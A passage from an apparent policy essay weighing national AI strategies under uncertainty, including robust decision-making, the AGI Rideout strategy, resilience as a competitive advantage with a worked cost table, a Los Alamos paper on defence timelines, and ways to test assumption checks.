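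"Assume the worst" could mean two different things. In the invented table, a government that plans as if the autonomous power view were true should choose frontier controls. A government that wants the best worst-case result across all the views should choose resilience, whose lowest result is 10, compared with 0 for deployment rules and −20 for frontier controls. Chorev and Predd's argument is closer to the second meaning, because they accept that nobody knows how AI will develop.

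Others start with the most likely future. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, reproduced in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman argue that confident AI policies rest on hidden assumptions. For example, people who prioritize frontier innovation assume that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose a base case and test their policies against more dangerous alternatives. In the table, a government whose base case was normal technology would first choose deployment rules, then learn from the test that these rules have a regret of 90 under autonomous power.

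In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry most about what countries will do if they believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike had less reason to fire first in a crisis. Similarly, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

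The Rideout strategy depends on a country being able to withstand a rival's lead long enough to respond. If the first country to reach AGI could disable everyone else's defences within weeks, resilience would need to be extraordinarily good to help. The strategy looks much stronger if the lead would be brief or the weapons would take a long time to build, because a country that believes it can survive being second has less reason to take risks to be first.

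### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic argument for resilience. He expects disruptive AI accidents to become common because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex, tightly connected systems. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only about one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson argues that countries should compete on the net benefit of AI, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

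He finds that the United States, China and the European Union all mention managing AI risks in their strategies, but none treats it as a source of national advantage. He compares reaching advanced AI first to winning a sprint, and using it over many years to running a marathon. In his example, the second country to reach advanced AI has costs 5% lower than the first's and eventually accumulates a larger net benefit.

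How soon this happens depends on how large the costs are. In this hypothetical case, both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the runner-up starts two years after the leader.

| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | From the start |
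| 120 | −20 | −14 | From the start, though both lose |

A 5% saving is therefore a strong competitive advantage only if the costs of AI are close to or greater than its benefits. The saving turns a yearly loss into a gain only when costs exceed benefits by no more than about 5%. If AI's costs are half its benefits, a two-year lead remains worth more than the saving for decades.

The illustration also leaves out the cost of resilience. If resilience cost the runner-up 5 a year, that would cancel the whole saving in the second row, and the runner-up would never catch up. Jackson's argument is stronger when applied to protection against other people's accidents. In his worse scenarios, damage spreads through supply chains and across borders, so even a country that hardly uses AI would be harmed. Such a country might gain from resilience without entering the race.

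### Defence programmes that last for decades

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) question the assumptions behind the existing US defence programme. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that defence planners have relied on developing the country's defences at the same rate as science gives its rivals new options, and they expect AI to make those rates diverge.

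The first Columbia-class submarine has been under construction since 2020 and is due to be finished in 2031. The class is supposed to serve until late this century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take about ten years. Science can now move much faster. At the rate of progress in predicting protein structures between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

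Generous and colleagues also challenge the assumption that trying thousands of solutions to a hard scientific problem costs too much. They estimate that a team of about six mathematicians might spend $1 million to produce one promising idea for breaking a code by factoring large numbers. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 for the thousand, each attempt could be about three million times less likely to succeed than the human idea and still be equally good value. The comparison applies only to problems where checking an answer costs little.

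They conclude that the country needs entirely new defences as well as improvements to existing ones. They call for a large effort to discover what threats AI could create and for closer work with AI companies. They also favour developing a wider range of responses to an attack, so that a single breakthrough could not disable the nuclear deterrent, though they acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

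The argument is a convincing reason to review plans that assume slow scientific progress, but a weaker reason to abandon a particular weapon, because a rival that designs a better submarine detector still has to build, test and deploy it. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they pointed out that a rival would keep one secret. They deliberately study the general conditions for new threats rather than specific threats, so their analysis doesn't show which existing programmes have become poor value. Their recommendations would expand the work of national laboratories such as their own.

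A planner could make the argument more specific by comparing warning and response times for each programme. If AI might help a rival find a way to track the navy's submarines within five years, and modifying them would take ten, the navy should prepare an alternative now.

### The price of robustness

Choosing a strategy that works acceptably under every view can mean giving up better results. In the invented table, resilience averages 3.3 less than frontier controls, and under normal technology it yields 20 less than deployment rules. Like an insurance premium, this sacrifice can easily be too large if the dangerous future is very unlikely. A government that tries to prepare for every imaginable future could also spend its whole budget on precautions.

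The other danger is vagueness. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that realising AI's benefits requires conditions in which people can live with AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough international stability to create those conditions. People with very different strategies could agree with this partly because it doesn't specify what to fund. Predd and colleagues intend it as a starting point for concrete strategies, so the vagueness is a problem only if those strategies never follow.

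The water agency's experience answers the objection about cost well. Checking the plan every five years prevented about 90 of the nearly 120 failures without changing the early actions. Later corrections would cost money, but only in the futures that needed them. Regular review works less well for AI if a crisis leaves no time to respond, or if the measure needed takes too long to build.

RDM can also make a vague strategy more specific, because an analyst can't model a general aspiration until someone defines what the government would do, what result would count as failure, and what event would change the plan. The federation's five pillars would need these definitions before anyone could calculate their regret.

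### Do assumption checks improve decisions?

Researchers have run few controlled tests of whether listing key assumptions improves analysis. A direct test would randomly assign some analysts to list and challenge their assumptions before making a judgement, then compare their results with those of analysts who worked as usual. RAND's water and insurance cases had no such comparison, and RAND was describing the success of its own method. Researchers have done some laboratory and field evaluations of RDM's charts and workshops, but its developers say much more is needed.

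In the insurance case, Congress might have renewed the guarantee even if nobody had exposed the assumption. The water case is somewhat better evidence, because the agency chose a different plan after seeing where its old one failed, but nobody knows what it would have chosen after an ordinary review that included climate change.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI extinction looked for the assumptions behind their disagreement, but the gap between the two groups stayed wide. This is also a reason for caution about assumption checks, though the study had no control group, and a check can help without changing anyone's forecast. For example, two officials who still disagree about the risk might discover that they support the same precaution.

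A better experiment would therefore measure decisions as well as forecasts. Researchers could give two groups the same evidence and an imaginary budget, but ask only one to list its assumptions and say what would change its plan. They could choose questions that resolve within a year, such as how soon an open AI model will match the best closed one, then calculate which group's spending would have worked better. They would also need to record how long the exercise took, because a small improvement might not justify delaying an urgent decision.
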